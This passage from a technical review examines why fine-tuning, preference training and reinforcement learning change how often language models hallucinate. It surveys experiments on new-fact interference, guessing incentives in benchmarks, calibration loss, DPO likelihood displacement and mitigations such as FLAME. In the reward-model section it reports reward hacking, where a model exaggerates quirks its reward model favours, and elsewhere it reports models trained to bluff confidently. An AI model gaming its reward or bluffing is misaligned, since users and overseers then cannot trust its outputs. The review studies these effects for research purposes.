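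To tell these apart, they taught the model up to a million invented facts, each placing a location in a country. In one version, they made the location names by recombining pieces of real ones ("Bergadena" comes from Bergamo and Pasadena). In the other, the names were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question format, countries and training settings were the same in both. If habit is the cause, both versions should do equal harm, and if capacity is the cause, the harm should grow with the number of facts, whatever the names look like.

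The model learned all of the new facts in both versions. Its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like locations, but by no more than about 4 points with random identifiers at any scale. Replacing the countries with invented names or random codes made little difference.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal state for each kind resembled its state for real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

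| Name of the new location | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause. If a million facts with random identifiers fit into the model with almost no harm, 8,000 ordinary ones can't have filled it. Even if each fact picks one of 200 countries, it holds less than 8 bits of information, so a million facts hold under 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights.

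The case against habit is weaker, because habits can depend on the situation. A random identifier looks nothing like a real name, so the model could learn to guess a country when it sees such an identifier and answer other questions as before. The steady rise in forgetting across the four kinds of name fits interference very well, but it might also fit a habit that spreads to questions in proportion to their resemblance to the training questions.

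### A memory in which similar names overlap

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network could store facts. Every subject x has a key k(x), a list of numbers that stands for the model's internal state when it reads the name. Every answer y has a direction u(y). The memory is a table of numbers, W, and the score of an answer is

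score(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x).

The model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes W so that a scores higher for j. But W is shared, so the same step also changes the scores for an old subject h:

change in score(y, h) = (push towards y) × (overlap between k(j) and k(h)).

The push depends on the learning rate and on how well the model already predicts the new answer. The overlap determines which old facts the push affects, and it equals the cosine similarity of the two keys if they have length 1.

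Suppose the score of "Italy" for Milan is 3.0 and the score of "Greece" is 2.0, so "Italy" leads by 1.0. Training on facts about invented towns in Greece then raises the score of "Greece" relative to "Italy" by 1.5 times the towns' overlap with Milan. If the towns have realistic names, with an overlap of 0.71, the increase is 1.07, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If they have random identifiers, with an overlap of 0.45, the increase is 0.68, and the model still answers correctly.

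A real training run contains thousands of pushes in different directions, and many of them cancel. What remains is a random disturbance whose typical size is proportional to

η × √( S / d ), where S = number of new facts × average squared overlap.

Here η is the learning rate and d is the length of the keys. The model forgets a fact when the disturbance exceeds the fact's margin, so forgetting is more likely with more new facts, more overlap, a higher learning rate or a smaller margin. This would explain why the model forgets MaybeKnown facts more often than HighlyKnown ones, since their margins are presumably smaller. It may also explain why penalties on the weights did so little. They limit the size of an update but not its overlap with old facts, whereas a penalty on the outputs acts directly on the scores of rival answers.

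The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it fails when the measured similarities are plugged in directly. For 10,000 name-like locations, S is 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000. For a million random identifiers, it is 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000, which is 40 times larger. The random identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, yet they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like locations. Perhaps much of the 0.45 reflects something common to all of the model's internal states, and the overlap that matters is far smaller. Kaplan and colleagues rightly say that their account predicts only the order of outcomes.

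Their own measurements of the model's internal state support the interference explanation more directly. As the model learned name-like locations, its internal state for the held-out subjects drifted by about 11% (measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity to the original). The drift stopped at about 5% when the model learned random identifiers instead, or when it learned name-like locations with self-distillation.

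Interference can make a model get a fact wrong without erasing it. Pushing "Greece" above "Italy" for Milan resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found, and they could recover the old facts by subtracting that shift. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of their models' errors may be failures to recall facts the models still hold, as with the hidden knowledge described earlier.

### How errors spread to other questions

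New facts do the most harm to questions that resemble the training questions, as expected if interference depends on similarity, but they also do some harm to questions that look unrelated. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested their models on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. Learning unknown answers to questions such as "Where is X located?" also lowered accuracy on questions such as "Who founded Y?". Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these absent kinds of fact, compared with up to 14 on the kinds in the training data. They take the harm to unrelated questions as support for the habit explanation, because a town's location has little to do with a company's founder.

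Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, suggest another reason. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but the questions about one attribute covered only unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute was 26 to 33 points lower than in a model fine-tuned only on known people, while accuracy on the other three was 1.5 points lower on average. Accuracy on real facts from EntityQuestions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

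The damage was greatest when the training data contained no known examples of an attribute. Replacing a small share of the known people with unknown ones did little harm if the other known examples of that attribute remained. When Dang and colleagues removed those examples, even a few unknown ones caused a large drop. They conclude that an entirely unfamiliar kind of fact does more harm than a high overall share of new facts. Removing examples also gives the model less practice at that kind of question, which could explain part of the drop.

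They then tested whether errors depend on a question's wording or its meaning. They trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and tested them on rewritten versions about known people. One version asks whether the year is even, which changes the meaning but keeps almost all of the words. Another keeps the meaning but changes most of the wording, asking whether someone's "year of birth, when considered as an integer" falls under "the category of odd values".

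| Test question, compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical form | 100% | 25.6 |
| Similar words, same meaning | 97% | 18.8 |
| Similar words, different meaning | 89% | 16.6 |
| Different words, same meaning | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different words, different meaning | 52% | 5.9 |

Wording clearly matters much more than meaning here. This may also explain the spread in the original experiment, where all the questions were short, came from templates and followed the same opening instruction. The term "semantic overlap", which Kaplan and colleagues use for their name-like locations, is therefore a little misleading. "Bergadena" has no meaning, but the model recognises it, like Milan, as the sort of name a city has.

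Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention. When a model begins its answer, it normally gives a lot of weight to the name in the question. As the share of unknown facts in the training data rose, both this weight and accuracy fell. The model presumably came to rely more on the rest of the question, which similar questions share. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the errors, both on the attribute with new facts and on the real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, the weight on the name fell further with the penalty than without it, so reduced attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

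The order of the training examples also matters. Dang and colleagues trained models mostly on examples about unknown people, with some about known people. When the known people made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Accuracy was lower when they shuffled the same examples together. Even a final 5% helped considerably, including on attributes that the known examples left out. None of the test questions was about people in the fine-tuning data, so the final examples can't have retaught the answers. Most of the facts must have survived, as they did when Zheng and colleagues retrained their model on half of the old questions.

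### The habit of answering

The habit explanation is older than any of these experiments. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) points out that the person writing training examples may know more than the model learning to imitate them. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman developed the idea in a 2023 talk about truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he divided hallucinations into wrong guesses and cases where a model just continues a pattern, for instance by failing to express uncertainty or question a false premise.

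*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out Schulman's argument in more detail. Suppose a training example asks who founded a certain movement and gives the right name. If the model already knows the name, training strengthens the link between the question and what the model knows, which is what the developer wants. If it doesn't know the name, it can memorise this one answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it can learn the only general lesson available, which is to answer such questions with a plausible name. Developers rarely know which facts a model holds, so they can't easily leave out the harmful examples.

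Commenters on the post objected that InstructGPT's SFT models hallucinated less than GPT-3. This is a fair objection to the claim that SFT always makes hallucination worse, but it doesn't refute Goldberg's argument, which concerns only questions that a model has to answer from memory and can't.

The blind guessing that *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* describes is a habit of this kind. The best evidence for it comes from changing the answers in the training data. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues replaced every unknown answer in their half-known, half-unknown dataset with "I don't know". The table shows the share of all test questions that each model, at its best stopping point, answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

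| Answers to unknown training questions | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The second model gave 7 points fewer correct answers and 35 points fewer wrong ones, which most users would consider a good trade. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both at the best point and after 50 passes, whereas the first model's fell. This difference isn't evidence for habit over interference, because replacing the answers removes both the encouragement to guess and the new facts.

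The timing of the damage favours interference over a habit of guessing as the main cause. A model gets the most practice at answering without knowledge early in training, before it has learned the new facts. If guessing were the main cause, one would expect some harm at that stage. But Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that unknown examples were nearly harmless early on and did their damage later, as the model learned them. Kaplan and colleagues found the same.

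Both explanations are probably right, but they apply to different errors. Interference explains why a model gets Milan wrong after learning about Bergadena, while habit explains why it names a founder when it never learned who the founder was. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments couldn't have detected the second kind of error, because the model could originally answer every test question.

### Short questions and long answers

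Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that can be answered in a few words, so a program can check each response against the correct answer. This check is slightly too strict. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examined 100 answers that it had marked wrong and found that 10 were paraphrases of the expected answer or were more or less specific than it. Long responses are much harder to check, because they may mix dozens of facts that the model knows with a few that it doesn't.

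The remedies are also easier to apply to short questions. Stopping early works when a model trains on one task, but a model that trains on many at once may need to stop at a different point for each. Filtering out unknown facts requires sampling 170 answers from the model per question, which came to more than 15 million for the whole dataset. For longer responses, someone would also have to split every example into separate facts and decide whether a sampled response contains each one. The developers of Llama 3 tried to keep their instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. FLAME, a study of longer answers, also found that examples containing new information made a model less factual. It is still unclear how large the effect is in a typical assistant, which trains on many kinds of task and makes only a few passes through the data. The small loss in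 the Alpaca test suggests that it may be modest.

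## Do preference training and reinforcement learning increase hallucination?

Preference training and reinforcement learning can make a model produce more falsehoods or fewer, depending mainly on what the training rewards. The answer also depends on which earlier model the trained model is compared with.

### InstructGPT's hallucination rates

Much of this debate goes back to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the InstructGPT release. Raters checked for made-up information in "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only information from the prompt. OpenAI also reported scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Higher scores are better.

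| Measure (%) | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information in closed-domain tasks | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 22.4 | 20.6 | 41.3 |

On closed-domain tasks, the RLHF model made up information more than twice as often as the SFT model, but less than half as often as GPT-3. It did better than both on TruthfulQA. These figures support the claim that RLHF increases hallucination, but only on closed-domain tasks and only compared with SFT.

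The paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives slightly different rates, 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. Both sources combine models of different sizes, so pooling can't explain the gap between 17.2% and 21%. The two figures may come from different versions of RLHF, since the paper covers one with pretraining text mixed in and one without. Either way, the RLHF model falls between the other two.

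The SFT model's low hallucination rate may come partly from its short answers, which give it fewer chances to make things up. In a separate test on toxic prompts, raters liked the SFT model's continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest it may have produced very short or degenerate text.

They also tested TruthfulQA with a prompt that tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. The table shows the percentage of the 175-billion-weight models' answers that were true, and the percentage that were both true and informative. The RLHF version is the one without pretraining text mixed into its RLHF training.

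| Prompt | Answers | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with sample answers | True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| | True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 |
| Instruction not to guess | True | 57.0 | 66.5 | 87.9 |
| | True and informative | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 |

When the models were told not to guess, the RLHF model gave false answers to 12% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-3. About half of the RLHF model's answers were true but uninformative, as expected from a model that often declines to comment. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RLHF always teaches models to bluff. But the smallest RLHF model trained with pretraining text did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

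### Rewards for long and confident answers

A reward that favours detail can raise the number of false claims by making answers longer. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *FLAME* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They applied SFT on 3,200 human-written responses, then DPO on helpfulness preferences that the SFT model supplied by judging its own answers. They measured factual accuracy with FActScore, which splits an answer into single claims, checks each one against reference text and reports the average share that are correct.

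| Test | Training | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| | SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Factual requests from AlpacaEval | SFT | 16.7 | 29.0 | 38.6 |
| | SFT and DPO | 22.9 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| FAVA (knowledge-heavy requests) | SFT | 21.2 | 25.8 | 54.4 |
| | SFT and DPO | 28.1 | 26.8 | 52.9 |

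DPO increased the number of false claims on all three tests, by 31%, 19% and 4%. It also increased the number of correct claims, by 17%, 37% and 33%, because the answers were 22% to 69% longer. The share of claims that were false clearly rose only in the biographies. A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time, so the extra detail evidently made them look more helpful. Whether this counts as more hallucination depends on the measure. The answers contained more false claims, which is worse for someone who relies on every claim, but a smaller share of the claims on the AlpacaEval requests were false.

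SFT increased false claims in the biographies more than DPO did. The base model, prompted with five example biographies, made 13.5 false claims per answer, half as many as after SFT. SFT had the opposite effect on InstructGPT, probably because closed-domain tasks supply the facts, whereas here the model had to write biographies from memory and the SFT examples contained facts new to it.

Confidence may work the same way as length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who compare responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. In the three-answer example, such a reward nearly eliminated "I don't know". But developers can ask raters for the opposite. OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedges too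 much. For example, it said there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. But it could still miss a false premise, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

Prolonged training can make a language model exaggerate even a slight bias in its reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights on clinical counselling and on creative writing. The reward model's scores kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues didn't measure hallucination,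 but training with a reward model that scores confident answers slightly higher could plausibly exaggerate confidence in the same way.

They reduced the problem by having another language model look for such habits during training and write penalties for them. With these penalties, the final scores were 3.80 and 60.5, higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone.

### When guessing pays

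A reward can encourage false answers even if it measures correctness perfectly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

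Suppose a guess has probability p of being right, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive when p > c / (1 + c). With no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose setting c = t / (1 − t), which makes guessing worthwhile only when p > t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but this would put the threshold at two thirds.)

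Reinforcement learning can train a model to do habitually what the same scoring rule rewards. Suppose a model answers half of a certain kind of question and declines the rest, and 30% of its guesses are right. It can't tell which ones are right, so it can only learn how often to answer. By the formula for the RLHF optimum, training multiplies the odds of answering by exp(s / β), where s is the expected score of a guess. The table shows the result for β = 0.1.

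| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Questions answered | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.30 | 95% | 67% |
| 1/3 | 0.07 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 2% | 1% |

With no penalty, the share of questions the model answers wrongly nearly doubles, even though the model has forgotten nothing and a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than "I don't know". A model that could tell which of its guesses were correct would do better, because training could then encourage only those guesses.

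Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold in each question's instructions.

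This is a good explanation of why developers might produce models that guess, but it isn't evidence that preference training makes models less truthful overall. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Loss of calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares calibration before and after alignment on a subset of MMLU, the multiple-choice test. The base model's probabilities for the options generally matched how often they were correct. After alignment training the match was much worse. GPT-4's TruthfulQA score improved considerably with RLHF, however, so one model can become less calibrated and more truthful at the same time. (OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA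 questions appeared in the RLHF data.)

Rewarding correctness can damage calibration. Suppose that on many similar two-option questions a model gives the first option a probability of 0.7, and that option is right 70% of the time. The expected rewards for the two options are 0.7 and 0.3. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first option by exp(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 55, which raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.99. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, but it now gives a probability of 0.99 to an option that is right only 70% of the time.

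Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination, either. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from them at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that predict text well can be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that can also decline to answer. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they show that a well-calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

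They don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a model could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. But that model would no longer match the distribution of its training text. Aligning a model without changing its output distribution would therefore also preserve the base model's tendency to make up facts such as birthdays.

Researchers can reduce the overconfidence by changing the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares ordinary RLHF with versions that adjust the reward for calibration. It measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A perfect score is zero. In one set of results, for a model that answered without reasoning first, an adjusted reward reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.01 on a test where about 89% of answers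 were right, and from 0.18 to 0.12 on one where about 77% were right. Accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point.

On a third test, the same model got only about 10% of the answers right. Its calibration error was 0.87 with ordinary RLHF, which implies an average confidence of about 96%. The adjusted reward reduced the error only to 0.80, so the method helped least on the test where the model was most overconfident. Merging the model's weights from before and after alignment can also restore calibration, as the next section explains.

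### When DPO makes both answers less likely

Lambert reports that, in practice, DPO tends to lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Ren and Sutherland offer an explanation they call the "squeezing effect", in which running DPO for too long on responses from another source makes even the desired outputs less likely.

The effect comes from how a model converts scores into probabilities. A training step against a rejected response lowers that response's score and raises the score of each other response in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the most probable of these rises the most. Suppose four responses have the probabilities below, and training takes one large step (of size 1) against the rejected one.

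| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.80 | 0.893 |
| Preferred | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Another | 0.09 | 0.049 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected response could lose at most 0.01 of probability, so nearly all of the 0.09 that the most probable response gained came from the other two. DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If the model could set each response's score separately, the side effects of pushing one response down and the other up would cancel exactly, and the preferred response would gain probability. In a real model, both responses are long sequences of tokens whose scores depend on the same weights, so the side effects cancel only partially.

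*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns low probability. It attributes this to the unregulated push against such answers rather than to preference training itself. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the movement of probability under DPO "likelihood displacement".

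Squeezing could increase or reduce hallucination, depending on whether the most probable response is true. Ren and Sutherland also suggest that a fine-tuned model may use facts from the answer to one question when answering another, or keep repeating simple phrases. These are plausible causes of false statements, but the link between squeezing and hallucination is still mostly a hypothesis.

In a small experiment by Lin and colleagues, DPO made a model less accurate even though the preferred answers were more accurate than the rejected ones. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model to write biographies. The preferred biographies came from the base model with access to retrieved documents, and the rejected ones came from the same model without them. The average share of correct claims was 55% with the documents and 39% without. After DPO, the share was 23.5%, compared with 35.7% for a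 model trained by SFT on the document-based biographies. The DPO model also made more false claims per biography, 34.9 compared with 23.7 for the SFT model.

DPO raised the share of correct claims to 41.6% when the base model wrote both biographies in each pair without documents and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to information in the retrieved documents that the model didn't know. Squeezing may also have contributed, since the model was unlikely to write the document-based biographies itself, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

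### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The most direct evidence that rewarding correct answers encourages guessing comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a key number missing. Every prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

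All four models declined fewer questions after training. The 7-billion-weight assistant version of Qwen2.5 declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. This is much better evidence than a comparison of different products, because it compares the same model before and after a single training stage.

However, the models were already poor at declining to answer at the start of training, when Song and colleagues report average refusal rates of no more than about 20%. They also counted a response as a refusal only if the final answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that correctly pointed out the missing number but put something else in the box would have counted as hallucinating.

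Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining to answer them largely solved the problem for three of the four models. Each cell in the table gives the result (%) after standard training, then the result after training that included the unanswerable problems. The factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

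| Model | Declined: word problems | Declined: factual questions | Correct: MATH500 | Correct: AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |

On three other mathematics tests, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 2. Song and colleagues call the loss minimal, which is fair for most of the tests but understates the drop on AMC 2023. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At 50%, the base Qwen model's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

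The reward may explain part of this drawback. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p the chance that the model would solve it if it were answerable. The average reward is q for declining and (1 − q) × p for answering, so declining is better rewarded when q > p / (1 + p). This threshold is one third for a problem the model would solve half of the time, and just under 5% for one it would solve 5% of the time. The reward can therefore favor declining hard problems even when they are very probably answerable.

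Song and colleagues conclude that the models learn to reason about their own uncertainty, and cite the factual questions as evidence that this extends beyond mathematics. The results don't establish this, because the study has no answerable factual questions. A useless model that declined every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably reduce refusals, since the same algorithm increases them when the reward encourages them.

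### Comparing released models

Hallucination rates for current products vary widely. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions without web search. Each question described a scientist and asked which of two similar candidates fitted, and one fact ruled out the wrong candidate. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the candidates' names. In a second test of 500 everyday choices, the rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

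These questions are designed to mislead, so the rates probably overstate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use. The tests also force a choice between two options, so they measure mistakes but not willingness to abstain. In many cases a model chose the wrong scientist even though it correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

We can learn little about alignment training from these figures because the models differ in size, pretraining data, reasoning and every later stage, any of which could account for a gap. Hu and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, where some associations are far more common than others. For example, a model given a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still answer "Einstein", because Einstein and special relativity appear together so often.

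The same problem affects comparisons that supposedly show the effect of alignment. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but the two have different base models. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI document as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but released reasoning models can differ from those models in ways besides reinforcement learning.

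Comparing an aligned model with its own base model is better, but it still combines the effects of several training stages. In the FLAME tests, Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant with 70 billion weights, made 43.6 false claims per biography, while the base model, given example biographies, made 13.5. Lin and colleagues take the chat model's many errors as a sign that standard alignment may encourage hallucination. This is reasonable for the whole process, but the figures can't show how much of the increase came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

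### Preference training aimed at factual accuracy

Rewarding accuracy reduces falsehoods, as one would expect if rewards for length and confidence increase them. Tian and colleagues did this by using DPO with pairs in which the preferred answer was the more factual one. Lin and colleagues, building on that work, found that training for accuracy alone makes a model worse at following instructions, and designed FLAME to avoid this.

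FLAME has a model sort instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't. For SFT, it uses human responses to the non-factual instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, and the base model's own responses to the factual ones, which avoids teaching the model unfamiliar facts. For DPO, it keeps the usual helpfulness pairs and adds pairs chosen for accuracy. To make these, a program splits several sampled answers into claims, checks the claims against retrieved documents and pairs the most accurate answer with the least accurate. It discards a pair if the two answers differ too much in helpfulness.

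The table compares false claims per answer on the three tests described earlier. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained with DPO for helpfulness.

| Training | Biographies | AlpacaEval requests | FAVA | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 35.0 | 34.6 | 26.8 | 50.0 |
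| SFT, then DPO for accuracy | 23.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 40.8 |
| FLAME | 28.5 | 25.5 | 22.2 | 51.2 |

DPO for accuracy made fewer false claims than SFT on all three tests, with the largest reduction, 38%, on FAVA. The number of correct claims changed by little more than one per answer, so the reduction didn't come just from writing less. FLAME made more false claims than DPO for accuracy but was considerably more helpful. FLAME also made fewer false claims and more correct ones than DPO for helpfulness on every test. These results are strong evidence that preference training doesn't have to increase hallucination, at least for DPO on a model of this size.

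Some of the gain may be specific to FActScore. Both FActScore and the accuracy reward split answers into claims and check them against retrieved text, so training could exploit weaknesses they share. The results on TruthfulQA are too inconsistent to settle this. Lin and colleagues scored the TruthfulQA answers by how closely their wording matched reference answers, and two common measures of this, BLEU and ROUGE, showed opposite trends between the SFT and DPO models.

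FLAME also reduces errors by training the model to give shorter answers on subjects it probably learned little about. When asked for a biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained for helpfulness wrote a detailed answer with many false claims, while the FLAME model's answer was relatively short. Both models wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a much better-known actor.

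## Can training limit the damage while still changing the outputs?

FLAME made a model more accurate by changing what the training rewards. Developers can also keep the same reward and try to limit training's other effects by holding the model's outputs, weights or training data close to what they were. Most of these methods work to some extent, but most also give up some alignment.

### A stronger KL penalty or more pretraining text

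RLHF already penalises KL divergence from a reference model, so an obvious way to protect old abilities is to raise β, the weight on that penalty. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, with GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. The reward on held-out prompts fell sharply, but the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered.

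The penalty probably failed because it applies only to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and seldom resembled these tests. A poor reference model can't explain the failure, since GPT-3 did better on both tests.

The method that worked better was to mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls it PPO-ptx, after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. It maximises

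E[ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × E[ log π(z) ].

The first average is the usual RLHF objective, with the SFT model as the reference. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. It falls if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, which covers far more than customers' prompts do. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight times as many pretraining passages as reinforcement learning samples. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more restored the SQuADv2 and DROP scores with little loss of reward, and raters liked the outputs about as much as before.

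The table shows how far the 175-billion-weight models ended up above or below GPT-3, in points.

| Test | RLHF, few-shot | With pretraining text | RLHF, zero-shot | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −17.8 | +0.2 | −20.6 | −4.5 |
| DROP | −7.5 | −1.9 | −14.5 | −12.3 |
| HellaSwag | −3.2 | +2.9 | −3.8 | +2.6 |
| French to English | −13.4 | −3.2 | −14.8 | −4.6 |

Most of the losses disappear, but the zero-shot DROP score hardly improves. The SFT model scored about as low on that test, so much of that loss may have occurred during SFT.

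The pretraining text also made the models less truthful, possibly because web text repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. With sample answers in the prompt, the largest model's share of true answers on TruthfulQA fell from 75.5% to 71.2%. The smallest model's share fell from 54.6% to 29.7%, erasing its entire gain from RLHF. The method is therefore risky for developers who want fewer falsehoods, at least with small models.

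The whole run for the largest model took little computation, less than 2% of what pretraining GPT-3 used. A bigger obstacle than computation is that few developers outside the original laboratory have a model's pretraining data.

### Choosing the target distribution

A KL penalty aims at a target distribution that nobody writes down, because the reward and β together determine it. Korbak and colleagues study the alternative of writing it down first, using a method that Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer chooses features φ that a text either has (1) or lacks (0), and the share of texts that should have each one. The target is then

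target(y) = ref(y) × exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … ) / Z,

where each λ takes the value that makes the share come out right. Among all distributions with the desired shares, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Training then minimises the forward KL from the target to the model.

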